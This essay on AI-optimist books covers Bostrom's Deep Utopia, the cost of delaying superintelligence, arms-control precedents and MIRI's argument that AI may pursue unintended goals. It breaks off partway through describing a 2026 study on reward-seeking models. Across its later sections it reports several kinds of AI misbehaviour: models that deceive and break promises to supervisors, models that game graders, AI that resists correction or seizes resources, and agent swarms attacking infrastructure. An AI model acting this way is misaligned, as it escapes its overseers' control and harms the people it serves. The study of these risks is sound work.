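The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer in a hundred years and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that we work perhaps 25% less, but that "greed has triumphed over sloth" and we have spent most of the gains on consumption. Some of that spending goes on goods whose value depends on outdoing other people. If two billionaires each want the world's longest yacht, economic growth can't satisfy both. That rivalry would outlast people's jobs, which AI would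 end because nobody would hire a person to do what a machine does better and more cheaply.

Bostrom doesn't find the loss of paid work very troubling. In an April 2024 review of the book on his blog, Peter McCluskey notes Bostrom's examples of people who don't work but haven't failed at anything, such as children and the retired. Bostrom proposes a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through conversation, sport, nature, the arts and spiritual life. In a paper on *Deep Utopia*, Agatonović (2025) points out that work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves. That is true of some work, but many jobs are closer to what Bostrom described to Levy. He said that giving up half one's waking hours to a job one neither enjoys nor believes in is "like a partial form of slavery".

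In his review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". Bostrom is mainly concerned with "deep redundancy", which also affects what people do in their free time. A retired person still exercises to stay healthy and studies to learn. In Bostrom's post-instrumental condition, nobody needs to make even these efforts. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles overnight, and an AI could edit a language into the brain.

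Bostrom's hardest example is raising children. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis describes an AI nanny who is emotionally responsive and "flawed in all the right ways". If a child would be better off with the nanny, then what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" always does the child some harm.

Suppose a father reads to his daughter every night. He might have four reasons, and they disappear at different points:

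| His reason | If he has only lost his job | If AI does everything better | If people can also redesign their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns to read | Remains | The nanny teaches her better | She could have the skill without lessons |
| It calms her | Remains | The nanny calms her better | She could adjust her own mood |
| He enjoys it | Remains | Remains | He could have the same enjoyment without the book |
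| She wants her father to do it | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless someone changes what she wants |

Losing his job gives the father more time to read to his daughter. Bostrom's nanny removes the two reasons that concern results, and if those were the only good reasons, he should let the nanny read to her instead. But most parents already know somebody who would do parts of the job better, and hardly anyone thinks they should give that person their children. A slightly worse bedtime story from her father may be worth more to the girl than a perfect one from a machine. The size of the gap matters, though. A father who insisted on treating his daughter's pneumonia himself would be doing wrong, and the nanny might be better than a parent by as much as a hospital is.

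### When people can change what they want

The last column of the table describes what Bostrom calls a plastic utopia, in which people can alter their bodies, moods, abilities and desires at will. Some of these changes would be plainly good. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing. Bostrom imagines an "exoskin", a layer of sensors too thin to feel, that would pull a hand off a hot plate without causing pain. Everybody could then live safely without pain.

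Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this power doesn't solve the problem of purpose, even though anyone who felt bored or useless could remove the feeling. People in this world could always feel happy, and even feel that their lives were full of meaning, but the worry is that the feelings would be wrong. If a man changed his brain so that staring at a blank wall seemed to him the noblest calling, he would be perfectly satisfied, and most of us would still think something had gone wrong with his life.

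We usually judge how well a life is going partly by whether the person gets what they want. That test is useful because wants are hard to change, so satisfying them takes effort. When people can choose their wants, any life can pass the test. They then need another way to decide what to want, and Bostrom's particle accelerator is meant to help them look for one.

If we could alter our own minds at will, we would also lose much of what shapes a life. Bostrom compares the things we have to do, such as earning the rent or brushing our teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He wonders whether we would become "contented pleasure blobs" without these tasks.

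### Pleasure and richness of experience

Bostrom offers five answers, which, according to The Independent, he calls "five rings of defence". Each adds something for people who find the previous ones insufficient.

He begins with pleasure, which he thinks educated people dismiss too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. He thinks mature technology could provide far greater pleasures that do no damage. He considers pleasure intellectually uninteresting but possibly the most important item on the list. He adds that ending the suffering of people and animals might alone be reason enough to want such a world.

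Many people would answer that pleasure about nothing is worth little. Bostrom suspects they would change their minds if they could try it. They might, but someone who has just felt the most intense pleasure in history can't judge it impartially, any more than someone who has just taken heroin can. We would need other evidence that the experience was valuable, such as the person still approving of it weeks later, with a clear head.

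Bostrom's second answer is richness of experience, which he calls "experience texture". People could take pleasure in things that deserve it, such as beauty, truth and goodness, with minds enlarged to appreciate them. He compares this to some traditional ideas of heaven, in which the blessed spend eternity contemplating God. Alexander notes that many scholars already spend their lives appreciating great books, and nobody calls those lives meaningless.

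However, an immortal scholar might run out of books. The Spectator's review says Bostrom cites the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who was seriously depressed by the thought that there might not be enough music to keep everyone happy once humanity had solved its problems. The reviewer finds this funny now that there is more recorded music than anyone could listen to, but Mill's worry makes more sense for people who live a very long time. Twelve notes can make about 62 billion ten-note melodies, and at five seconds each, someone could hear them all in under 10,000 years. Twenty-note melodies would last over a quadrillion years at ten seconds each, but hardly any would be worth hearing, and many would sound nearly the same.

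Bostrom isn't sure whether people would run out of interesting things. He suggests they could learn to care about finer distinctions, but this leads back to the blank-wall problem if they take it far enough. His better suggestion is that some pleasures don't depend on novelty. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on one's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

### Doing things nobody needs

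In Bostrom's first two answers, people only sit and enjoy themselves. His third is activity for its own sake, which philosophers call autotelic. The blogger Daniel Smith lists some of Bostrom's suggestions for people who bore easily, including building sandcastles, bird-watching and witty conversation. Bostrom also describes a friend who never seems bored, because he is always going to conferences and writing papers on various subjects.

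The friend is a weaker example than the sandcastles, because he presumably hopes that his papers are right and that someone will learn from them. Neither hope would make sense if AI had already worked everything out. Davis reports that Bostrom finds many activities people believe they value for their own sake are partly useful, and lose their appeal when the usefulness goes. Chess is more encouraging. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and millions of people still play. But few of them live for chess alone, and those who do can win money and fame.

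Bostrom's fourth answer is that people who want something to strive for can give themselves artificial purposes. His example is golf. Nobody needs a ball to go into 18 holes, and a golfer could carry it to each one by hand. But he makes using a club part of the goal, so that only his own effort can achieve it. In utopia, people would have to rule out many more shortcuts, but the principle is the same. As Alexander says, climbers could already take a helicopter up Everest, and everyone understands why that doesn't count.

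Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He imagines that scientists understand weightlifters' genes and training perfectly, so a computer can predict exactly how much each athlete will be able to lift in two years. The athletes could only compete over who followed the programme most faithfully, and one might lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one.

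This is a good objection to sport as a contest, but a weaker one to sport as a private challenge. Someone who expects to finish 8,000th in a marathon knows they won't win and runs anyway. Competitors could also ban the predictions, as golfers ban carrying the ball. The problem with bodies is harder to solve, because people would have to agree on which advantages are unfair when every advantage has been chosen by someone.

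Some climbers will say that Everest means nothing if a robot can rescue them. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where people have suspended utopia and a fall can really kill. This was Alexander's favorite idea in the book, and he was sorry that Bostrom didn't develop it. He asks what should happen if a climber lying in a crevasse shouts that she regrets her choice. If the machines save her, the danger was never quite real, but if they don't, a society that could prevent every death is letting one happen so that a hobby will feel important. Alexander thinks arguing about such rules could itself give people a purpose, because politics would continue.

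### Being needed by somebody in particular

Bostrom's last answer is the strongest. He thinks some purposes would be real even in a solved world, because they come from other people and from shared traditions. If Ann cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to do something herself, a machine can't give him what he wants by doing it for her. Ben might even adopt such a wish on purpose, as a gift to Ann if she needed something to do.

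Alexander finds the deliberate version "a little gimmicky". In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the climb makes a real difference. His criticism is fair, because the first person could end the sadness at any time by dropping the pledge.

The podcast's host gave a better example, a wedding speech. The couple would be disappointed if their friend had an AI write it, however good it was. They want the speech not to keep him busy but because it shows that he has thought about them, which an AI can't do on his behalf. Similarly, Bostrom says that if a family sent robots to perform a ritual its ancestors had handed down, it wouldn't have kept the tradition going. This is also why the father's fourth reason lasts longest.

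These ties could still weaken. Bostrom accepts that AI companions might become better friends than people, just as some people are better friends than others. He wonders whether our dislike of the idea is a prejudice that the next generation won't share. A girl who grew up with the nanny might not ask for her father. Alexander sees a different weakness in religious duties. If superintelligent people could find out which religion was true, worship might become as routine as paying taxes, and if they found that atheism was true, there would be no god to worship.

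Bostrom hopes that people would also notice what he calls quiet values, which are subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving a beautiful shape to one's life. He thinks pain and injustice now hide these values, as the sun hides the stars by day. Astronomers can check that the stars are there, but it is harder to check for a hidden value. If someone in a comfortable world began to care intensely about the shape of her life, she might have discovered a value that had always existed or might just have needed something to care about.

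### Does a meaningful life have to do any good?

A life can be pleasant and busy without being meaningful, so Bostrom treats meaning separately. He considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life is directed towards what is good and produces some of it. People in utopia would fail this standard because anything good they could produce would come about anyway. Bostrom questions whether a meaningful life has to produce something good. People could still direct themselves towards the good by being virtuous and loving and appreciating what is good around them, and they would have better opportunities to do this than we have.

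Hammerton then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". As the name suggests, it concerns a purpose that covers much of a person's life and is directed at something beyond it. He notes that, under this theory, a life can have meaning without actively producing good.

We can test this disagreement by considering people alive now. A woman who is too ill to leave her bed may follow a famine charity's work with love and hope, and few would say that this adds no meaning to her life. If a healthy millionaire felt the same love but never gave anything, we would think that love rather hollow. Appreciation seems to be enough to add meaning when a person can't help. People in utopia can't help, so they are more like the woman than the millionaire, which favours Bostrom. But we also think it is a misfortune that the woman can't do more, and everyone in utopia would share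 that misfortune.

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom says beauty and pleasure may make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't say how much of them it would take. Without that, we can't tell whether utopia would be worth the loss. Bostrom also doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, and the book lacks a proper conclusion because a fictional dean stops the last lecture before the lecturer can finish. Hammerton enjoyed much of the book, but he thinks many readers will remain unconvinced that deep redundancy deserves so much attention.

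Chapman (2026) is calmer about this question in his essay *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (a eucatastrophe is a sudden turn for the better that averts disaster). He thinks people would find different things meaningful, as they constantly do already, but needn't find fewer. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many of the rest mostly enjoy the company, which they could have without the job. He also thinks people go wrong by looking for meaning in the future instead of in what they are doing. If so, losing a future to strive for might do them good. This view offers less to a doctor who finds meaning in curing people than to someone who enjoys an ordinary afternoon.

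### Whose utopia is it?

Alexander wanted Bostrom's book to include a story set in utopia. It contains several stories, but as far as Alexander could tell, none of them is set there. Such a story would have been a good test of whether an outsider could recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful. Alexander wasn't sure he could write one himself. He could imagine sports, communities and rituals, but not how a whole world without limits would fit together. He eventually suggests that people might spend a century living as Napoleon, with little or no memory of utopia, which would mean choosing to face some problems again after solving them all.

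McCluskey doubts that Bostrom's values will last long enough to matter. Bostrom worries about purpose as an academic in a rich Western country might, and he mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. McCluskey thinks this last point is a stronger argument than the book's main ones. He expects his own feelings about purpose would change a great deal if he lived for millions of years. Davis goes further and doubts that a plastic utopia would contain anybody recognisably human. She expects mostly new kinds of beings, and finds it odd that Bostrom considers only humans, since he co-founded an organisation for people who want to move beyond human limits.

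These objections make the book less useful as a guide to the distant future, but its question is still worth asking. The first people to live with a superintelligence would have roughly our values, and they would decide whether to change them.

McCluskey also complains that Bostrom raises the old fear, associated with the economist Thomas Malthus, that the population will grow until everyone is poor again, but says too little for readers to judge how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be. If AI made the world a million times richer and growth then stopped, a population that doubled every 30 years would be back to its old income per person in about 600 years, a short time by utopian standards. People could prevent this by having fewer children, but if they were immortal they would have to keep to that for ever. The book's assumption of good government therefore has to hold permanently, not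 just through one dangerous transition.

### Does imagining paradise make people careless?

*Deep Utopia* could leave readers less afraid of AI, even though Bostrom doesn't argue that the danger is small. Its five hundred pages about a world where everything went well make that world easier to picture, and people tend to think that what they can easily picture is more likely. McCluskey presumes that Bostrom intended some effect like this, and that he wrote the book partly to make people less likely to turn against AI altogether out of fear. Davis reports that Bostrom has worried in interviews about public feeling turning too far against AI, because he regards permanent technological stagnation as an existential risk only slightly better than extinction.

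But he told Clearer Thinking that he wasn't trying to "sell utopia", and most of the book is about what people might lose if all went well. Many readers will finish it more uneasy about success than they were before, which gives them little reason to hurry.

Others think the danger is having no picture of a good future. Chapman says we are less likely to get one if we can't imagine it. Cave (2026), a Cambridge academic writing on a Google DeepMind website, argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* that averting apocalypse isn't enough and people also need visions of utopia. With the turmoil of the twentieth century in mind, Cave asks for humility as well as hope. McCluskey says it is hard to steer towards anything if we only discuss what to avoid, though he adds that Bostrom offers little reassurance about reaching a good future safely.

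The better humanity's future could be, the worse it would be to lose it permanently. Someone who expects the next thousand years to be a slightly more comfortable version of the present should be less alarmed by that loss than someone who expects lives as good as the ones Bostrom imagines. By the same reasoning, never building superintelligence could be a great loss. Whether this is a reason for caution or speed depends on whether waiting would only postpone the good future or rule it out, and on how much weight to give the people who would die in the meantime. Bostrom considers those people in later work on when to build superintelligence.

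## Does slowing AI down cost more than it saves?

Optimists often combine two arguments against slowing AI down. One is that people would die or remain poorer while waiting for superintelligence, because a more capable AI could have brought cures and wealth sooner. The other is that a country that holds back will lose the lead to one that doesn't. Either argument can hold without the other. If every country slowed down together, nobody would gain a lead, but sick people would still wait longer for cures. And a government might fear a rival's AI-guided weapons even if AI cured nothing.

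In September 2023, Reid Hoffman dismissed calls to halt AI development as "foolish" and "anti-humanist", as Prakash (2023) reported in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato compare worldwide coordination to herding cats that are armed and tribal and worship different gods, and say it gets harder as the technology gets more powerful. The week the book came out, Hoffman told Goldman that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how strong the competition was and why America had to stay at the forefront.

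Kurzweil also combines the two arguments. He didn't sign the 2023 pause letter, explaining that anyone who agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or nations that refused. He also thought a pause would delay valuable work in medicine, education and energy.

### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year out of 8.2 billion. Suppose superintelligence would either end all these deaths as soon as it arrived or kill everyone. Delaying it by a year would then mean 62 million more deaths. If researchers used the year to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, they would save 82 million lives on average. The deaths from delay would equal the lives saved if the reduction were about 0.75 percentage points, the share of the world's population that dies in a year.

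Whether a delay can pass this test depends on how large the risk is. If someone estimates the risk at 20%, a year's delay is justified as long as they expect research in that year to lower it to 19.25%. At an estimate of 0.5%, no delay would be justified, because even removing the whole risk wouldn't make up for the deaths. Hoffman has said that the chance of catastrophe is "above zero", which is consistent with both estimates.

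The threshold also depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and whose lives count. The last two rows of this table include everyone born in the next thousand years, assuming births continue at today's rate of about 130 million a year.

| Deaths AI would prevent | Whose lives count | Cost of a year's delay | Lives lost in extinction | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | People now alive | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 0.76 percentage points |
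| A tenth | People now alive | 6.2 million | 8.2 billion | 0.076 points |
| All | The next 1,000 years as well | 62 million | 138 billion | 0.045 points |
| A tenth | The next 1,000 years as well | 6.2 million | 138 billion | 0.0045 points |

Even if we count the next million years, a small improvement in AI safety may not justify a delay, because waiting also prolongs our exposure to other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) notes that a superintelligence people controlled could protect them from these risks. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers, and to raise it if it is small. If the other risks add up to 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points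 to be worthwhile, however many future generations we count. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

No AI would end death on the day it arrived, but that lag alone doesn't make delay less harmful. If cures take ten years to follow superintelligence and superintelligence comes a year late, the cures come a year late too. Delay does less harm if something else is holding the cures up. If a drug has to go through a five-year clinical trial, for example, a pause in building better AI may not affect the patients at all.

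### Russian roulette or surgery?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics of the AI companies sometimes make. He considers only people now alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that, if all went well, superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years, so on these figures launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it if the chance of extinction is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

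These limits are so high because the alternative is never building superintelligence. Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. They should stop waiting when another year of research would save fewer people than would die that year. The third column below gives some of his results.

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Yearly reduction in that risk | Bostrom's best delay | Best delay at the actual death rate |
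|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The last column corrects for a simplification in Bostrom's model. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. Most people die old, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies. Putting the actual death rate of about 0.75% into his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to 11 years in one case. The longest delays in the column are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they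 aged. Even so, Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually modest depends a good deal on the 2.5% rate.

Bostrom's advice about when to pause is more robust. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one version of the model, the risk falls 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year, then much more slowly. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about 16 months. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means developing AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before releasing it widely.

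He also points out that a breakthrough against ageing would make waiting much less harmful, since most people could wait decades for a safer superintelligence and still live to benefit from it. Kurzweil expects that from around 2030 medicine will add at least a year to the life expectancy of health-conscious people each year. If he is right, they will have much less to lose from a delay after that.

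### Who agrees to the operation?

The comparison with surgery is incomplete because a patient can refuse an operation, while anyone who launches a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everybody, and people's interests differ greatly. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for her if it lowers the risk of extinction by that much. An 80-year-old man, whose chance of dying within the year is about 5%, would need a reduction some 70 times as large. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so he thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

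In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, because many people alive today care about them. This second objection is a strong one against using the model to guide policy, since most parents would regard the end of humanity as worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

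In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he wouldn't endorse as the whole truth. He added that governments do spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. He is right about the spending, but a government can neglect people who will live in 2500 without being willing to risk that they are never born. He also says in the paper that his results don't support any particular policy.

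### If one country slows down

Even if a worldwide delay would save lives, a delay by one country might not. The race argument holds only if a rival would carry on and its victory would be worse than the extra danger of going fast. How much worse that victory would be matters a great deal, because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten people in both countries, whichever one built it.

Suppose two governments each think that losing the race would be a fifth as bad as extinction. If both keep an agreement to go slowly, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of extinction is 2%. The expected loss for each is equivalent to about a 12% risk of extinction. A government that breaks the agreement is certain to win. It does better by cheating if racing raises the risk of extinction to 5%, but worse if racing raises it to 30%. Even at 30%, though, a government that expects its rival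 to race would do better by racing too, so each needs to be able to see what the other is doing.

Hoffman's argument is therefore persuasive if the danger from AI is small, but much less so if it is large. His comments on DeepSeek also weaken it. He told Goldman that, as far as he knew, DeepSeek had needed access to ChatGPT to train its model, and that he expected developers to use large models to train many effective smaller ones. If Chinese developers learn from American models, China soon shares some of what America gains by going faster, and would get less help if America slowed down.

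A country that is ahead can also slow down for a while without losing its lead. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power, which they should not squander. An advantage based on chips would shrink only gradually if American companies spent longer on testing. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to pause and work on safety, because the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But he notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, and that it isn't clear which company that is.

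### Have states ever held back a technology?

Hoffman and Beato say that if people can create a technology, they will. States have nevertheless agreed to limit several, with mixed results.

| Technology | Agreement | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1968 treaty to stop their spread | Inspectors track uranium and plutonium | Nine countries have them, while President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
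| Biological weapons | 1972 ban | No inspections | The Soviet Union signed and secretly ran a huge programme |
| Medium-range missiles | 1987 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union | Inspectors visited bases and watched the destruction | The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the US withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 1987 protocol | Scientists measure them in the air | Countries phased out about 99%, and scientists traced later illegal emissions to eastern China |

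These cases count against the claim that rivals cannot coordinate. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they made agreements on nuclear weapons, the most powerful technology in the table. Inspections helped but didn't guarantee success.

However, the great powers limited nuclear weapons only after they had built thousands, and they kept them. Manufacturers could replace ozone-destroying chemicals with others that worked nearly as well, but superintelligence has no obvious substitute. AI is also useful for almost everything, so giving it up would be a far greater sacrifice for governments than giving up a type of missile. Given this record, a limited agreement on AI looks possible, but a permanent ban looks less likely.

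Bostrom suggests one such agreement, in which the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if American and Chinese projects were level as dangerous systems approached. Inspectors would perhaps confirm that each country's biggest AI centres were idle, which is easy to check. They would also need to know where the advanced chips were, which is feasible because few companies can make them and large data centres use a lot of electricity. A less costly agreement would let the centres keep running existing models for customers, but the same chips also train new models, so inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart without learning each side's secrets.

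Better software would make a limit on chips harder to enforce every year. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a dangerous model each year, a limit that started at 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,000 after five years. Bostrom warns that if chips and software kept improving during a pause, AI might leap forward when the pause ended. He also fears that policing a long ban could require oppressive control.

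Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in AI. It recommends drawing on decades of arms control to design checks that work between rivals who don't trust each other. It also proposes an international body to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That would be fairer than letting a few democracies decide for everyone. But governments would take years to set it up, and AI is moving much faster than the treaties in the table did.

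### The companies ask for more time

In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. The OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him. He fears that a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

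Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still thinks an extra year or two would be worth it. In the simple calculation above, if AI ended all deaths, a two-year delay would mean about 124 million deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to make up for them. Amodei gives no figure, but he thinks researchers could use the time to "greatly reduce" the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

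Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. This fits Bostrom's view that time is most valuable once dangerous systems are close. It is harder to square with Haggstrom's essay, in which he attacked both men as accelerationists and worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to go faster.

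Amodei proposes slowing AI development rather than halting it. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading lab, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed his call to slow down, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). With the heads of three rival companies in favour, coordination looked less hopeless than *Superagency* had suggested, at least within one country.

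Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The ban is reasonable, since companies could use safety as an excuse to avoid competing. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies wouldn't be making an agreement with each other.

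In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic, which is another reason for governments to set its terms.

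Hoffman applauded Amodei's plan in his essay that month, but said that a complete moratorium would need a degree of global cooperation found only in "a more utopian world". According to *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he also urged more caution about slowing development in response to possible risks in an interview with *The Washington Post*. He accepted that people could use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but said it could also strengthen cyber defences and speed up vaccine research.

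He also proposed free AI assistants to help Americans with medical, educational and legal problems, so that people would benefit from the start instead of waiting as long as a generation. A slowdown would then do less harm, because companies could spread the AI they already have while taking longer over more powerful models. A patient could get an earlier diagnosis from an existing system, for example, without waiting for superintelligence.

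## Do the books answer the argument that AI may pursue goals nobody intended?

Whether it is worth waiting for a safer superintelligence depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be, which the optimistic books rarely estimate. People who fear extinction from AI usually argue that AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, gives a shorter version in *The Problem*.

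### Five premises

1. AI will surpass people. In about a year, Go programs went from losing to every professional to beating the best of them, and MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level in other fields.
2. Training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its makers want. Evolution got people to eat well by giving them a taste for sweet and fatty food, and the same taste now leads them to junk food.
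3. Many goals give an AI a reason to gain resources and resist correction. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, more fuel will help, and it will fail if somebody switches it off.
4. A capable enough system could succeed. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* compares plans for trapping a superintelligence to the schemes of five-year-olds, who don't know what will give them away to a parent.
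5. There may be no second chance. Engineers can test a space probe on Earth, but if it fails near Mars they can't bring it back for repairs.

None of this requires an AI to have feelings. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. Companies want to sell AIs that can finish long, complicated projects, which requires similar persistence. MIRI argues that such an AI will treat people who interfere as obstacles.

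The conclusion depends on all five premises. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't act soon, which requires being about 98% sure of each premise on average, given the ones before it. Being 80% sure of each would put the chance at 33%, and being 50% sure would put it at 3%. An optimist can therefore defeat the argument by refuting one premise, but casting some doubt on all five still leaves a risk that few people would accept.

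### What the books say about each premise

Kurzweil and Socher depend on the first premise, that someone will build superintelligence, and Bostrom takes it for granted. Mollick considers superintelligence possible but thinks it more likely that AI will keep improving under human control. Hoffman and Beato think prediction is too hard for anyone to be confident. The Argument's reviewer believes most people stay calm about superintelligence because they doubt that anyone will build it, but Kurzweil and Socher can't reassure their readers that way.

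Only Kass rejects the second premise outright, telling McKinsey that people have proved good at alignment. Kurzweil explains how training can go wrong and hopes research will fix it. Mollick illustrates the problem with an AI that makes paper clips. Hoffman and Beato trust developers to release their systems and correct them, and Bostrom supposes in *Deep Utopia* that the problem is already solved.

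The books give much less attention to the third premise, that a misaligned AI would resist people. Without it, such an AI would be a faulty product rather than an opponent. Bostrom argued for the premise in 2014, and Mollick's paper-clip story depends on it. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, leaving no separate AI to resist them. Hoffman and Beato mention the fear but attribute it partly to science fiction, which doesn't refute the premise.

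Several of the books describe AI as a partner, which suggests another reply. Economists know that a lawyer who types faster than her secretary can still gain by employing him, because her time is worth more in court. A superintelligence might keep people around for the same reason. MIRI answers that people didn't keep trading with horses once they had cars. An AI can also copy itself, and a lawyer who could do that for less than her secretary's wage wouldn't need him either.

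Kurzweil and Mollick largely accept the fourth premise, though Kurzweil hopes that defensive AI would help. The optimists disagree with MIRI most clearly about the fifth premise. Hoffman and Beato have to reject it, because developers can't correct a system that has escaped their control. Kurzweil expects a gradual change in which each generation of AI must win acceptance in the market. Mollick turns to more immediate problems.

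In this table, a dash means that the premise plays no part in the book's main argument.

| Book | 1. AI surpasses people | 2. Training may give it the wrong goals | 3. It seeks resources and resists correction | 4. It could succeed | 5. No second chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superagency* | Leaves open | Expects users to reveal faults and developers to fix them | Mentions the fear without refuting it | Leaves open | Rejects in practice |
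| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Accepts | Accepts, and hopes for a technical solution | Expects merging to prevent it | Largely accepts | Rejects in practice |
| *Co-Intelligence* and *Co-Existence* | Thinks it possible | Accepts | Accepts in a thought experiment | Thinks it possible | Postpones |
| *Deep Utopia* | Assumes | Assumes somebody has solved it | Sets aside | Sets aside | Sets aside |
| *The Next Renaissance* | Thinks it possible | Kass rejects it in an interview | – | Lists it as a risk | – |
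| *The Eureka Machine* | Accepts | – | – | – | – |
| *We Are as Gods* | Expects rapid progress | – | – | – | – |
| *Brave New Words* | – | – | – | – | – |

Khan can leave out the argument about unintended goals, since a chatbot can teach algebra without surpassing human abilities. Socher has less reason to leave it out, because he promises a superintelligence that improves itself.

### Models that work for the grader

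Most of these books appeared before researchers had good ways to test the second premise on leading AI models. The most direct test came in July 2026 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI.

Developers now teach models many skills by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

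In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a capable model might not believe a prompt or might suspect a test.

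Both copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they couldn't finish without it. This is how often they broke the promise:

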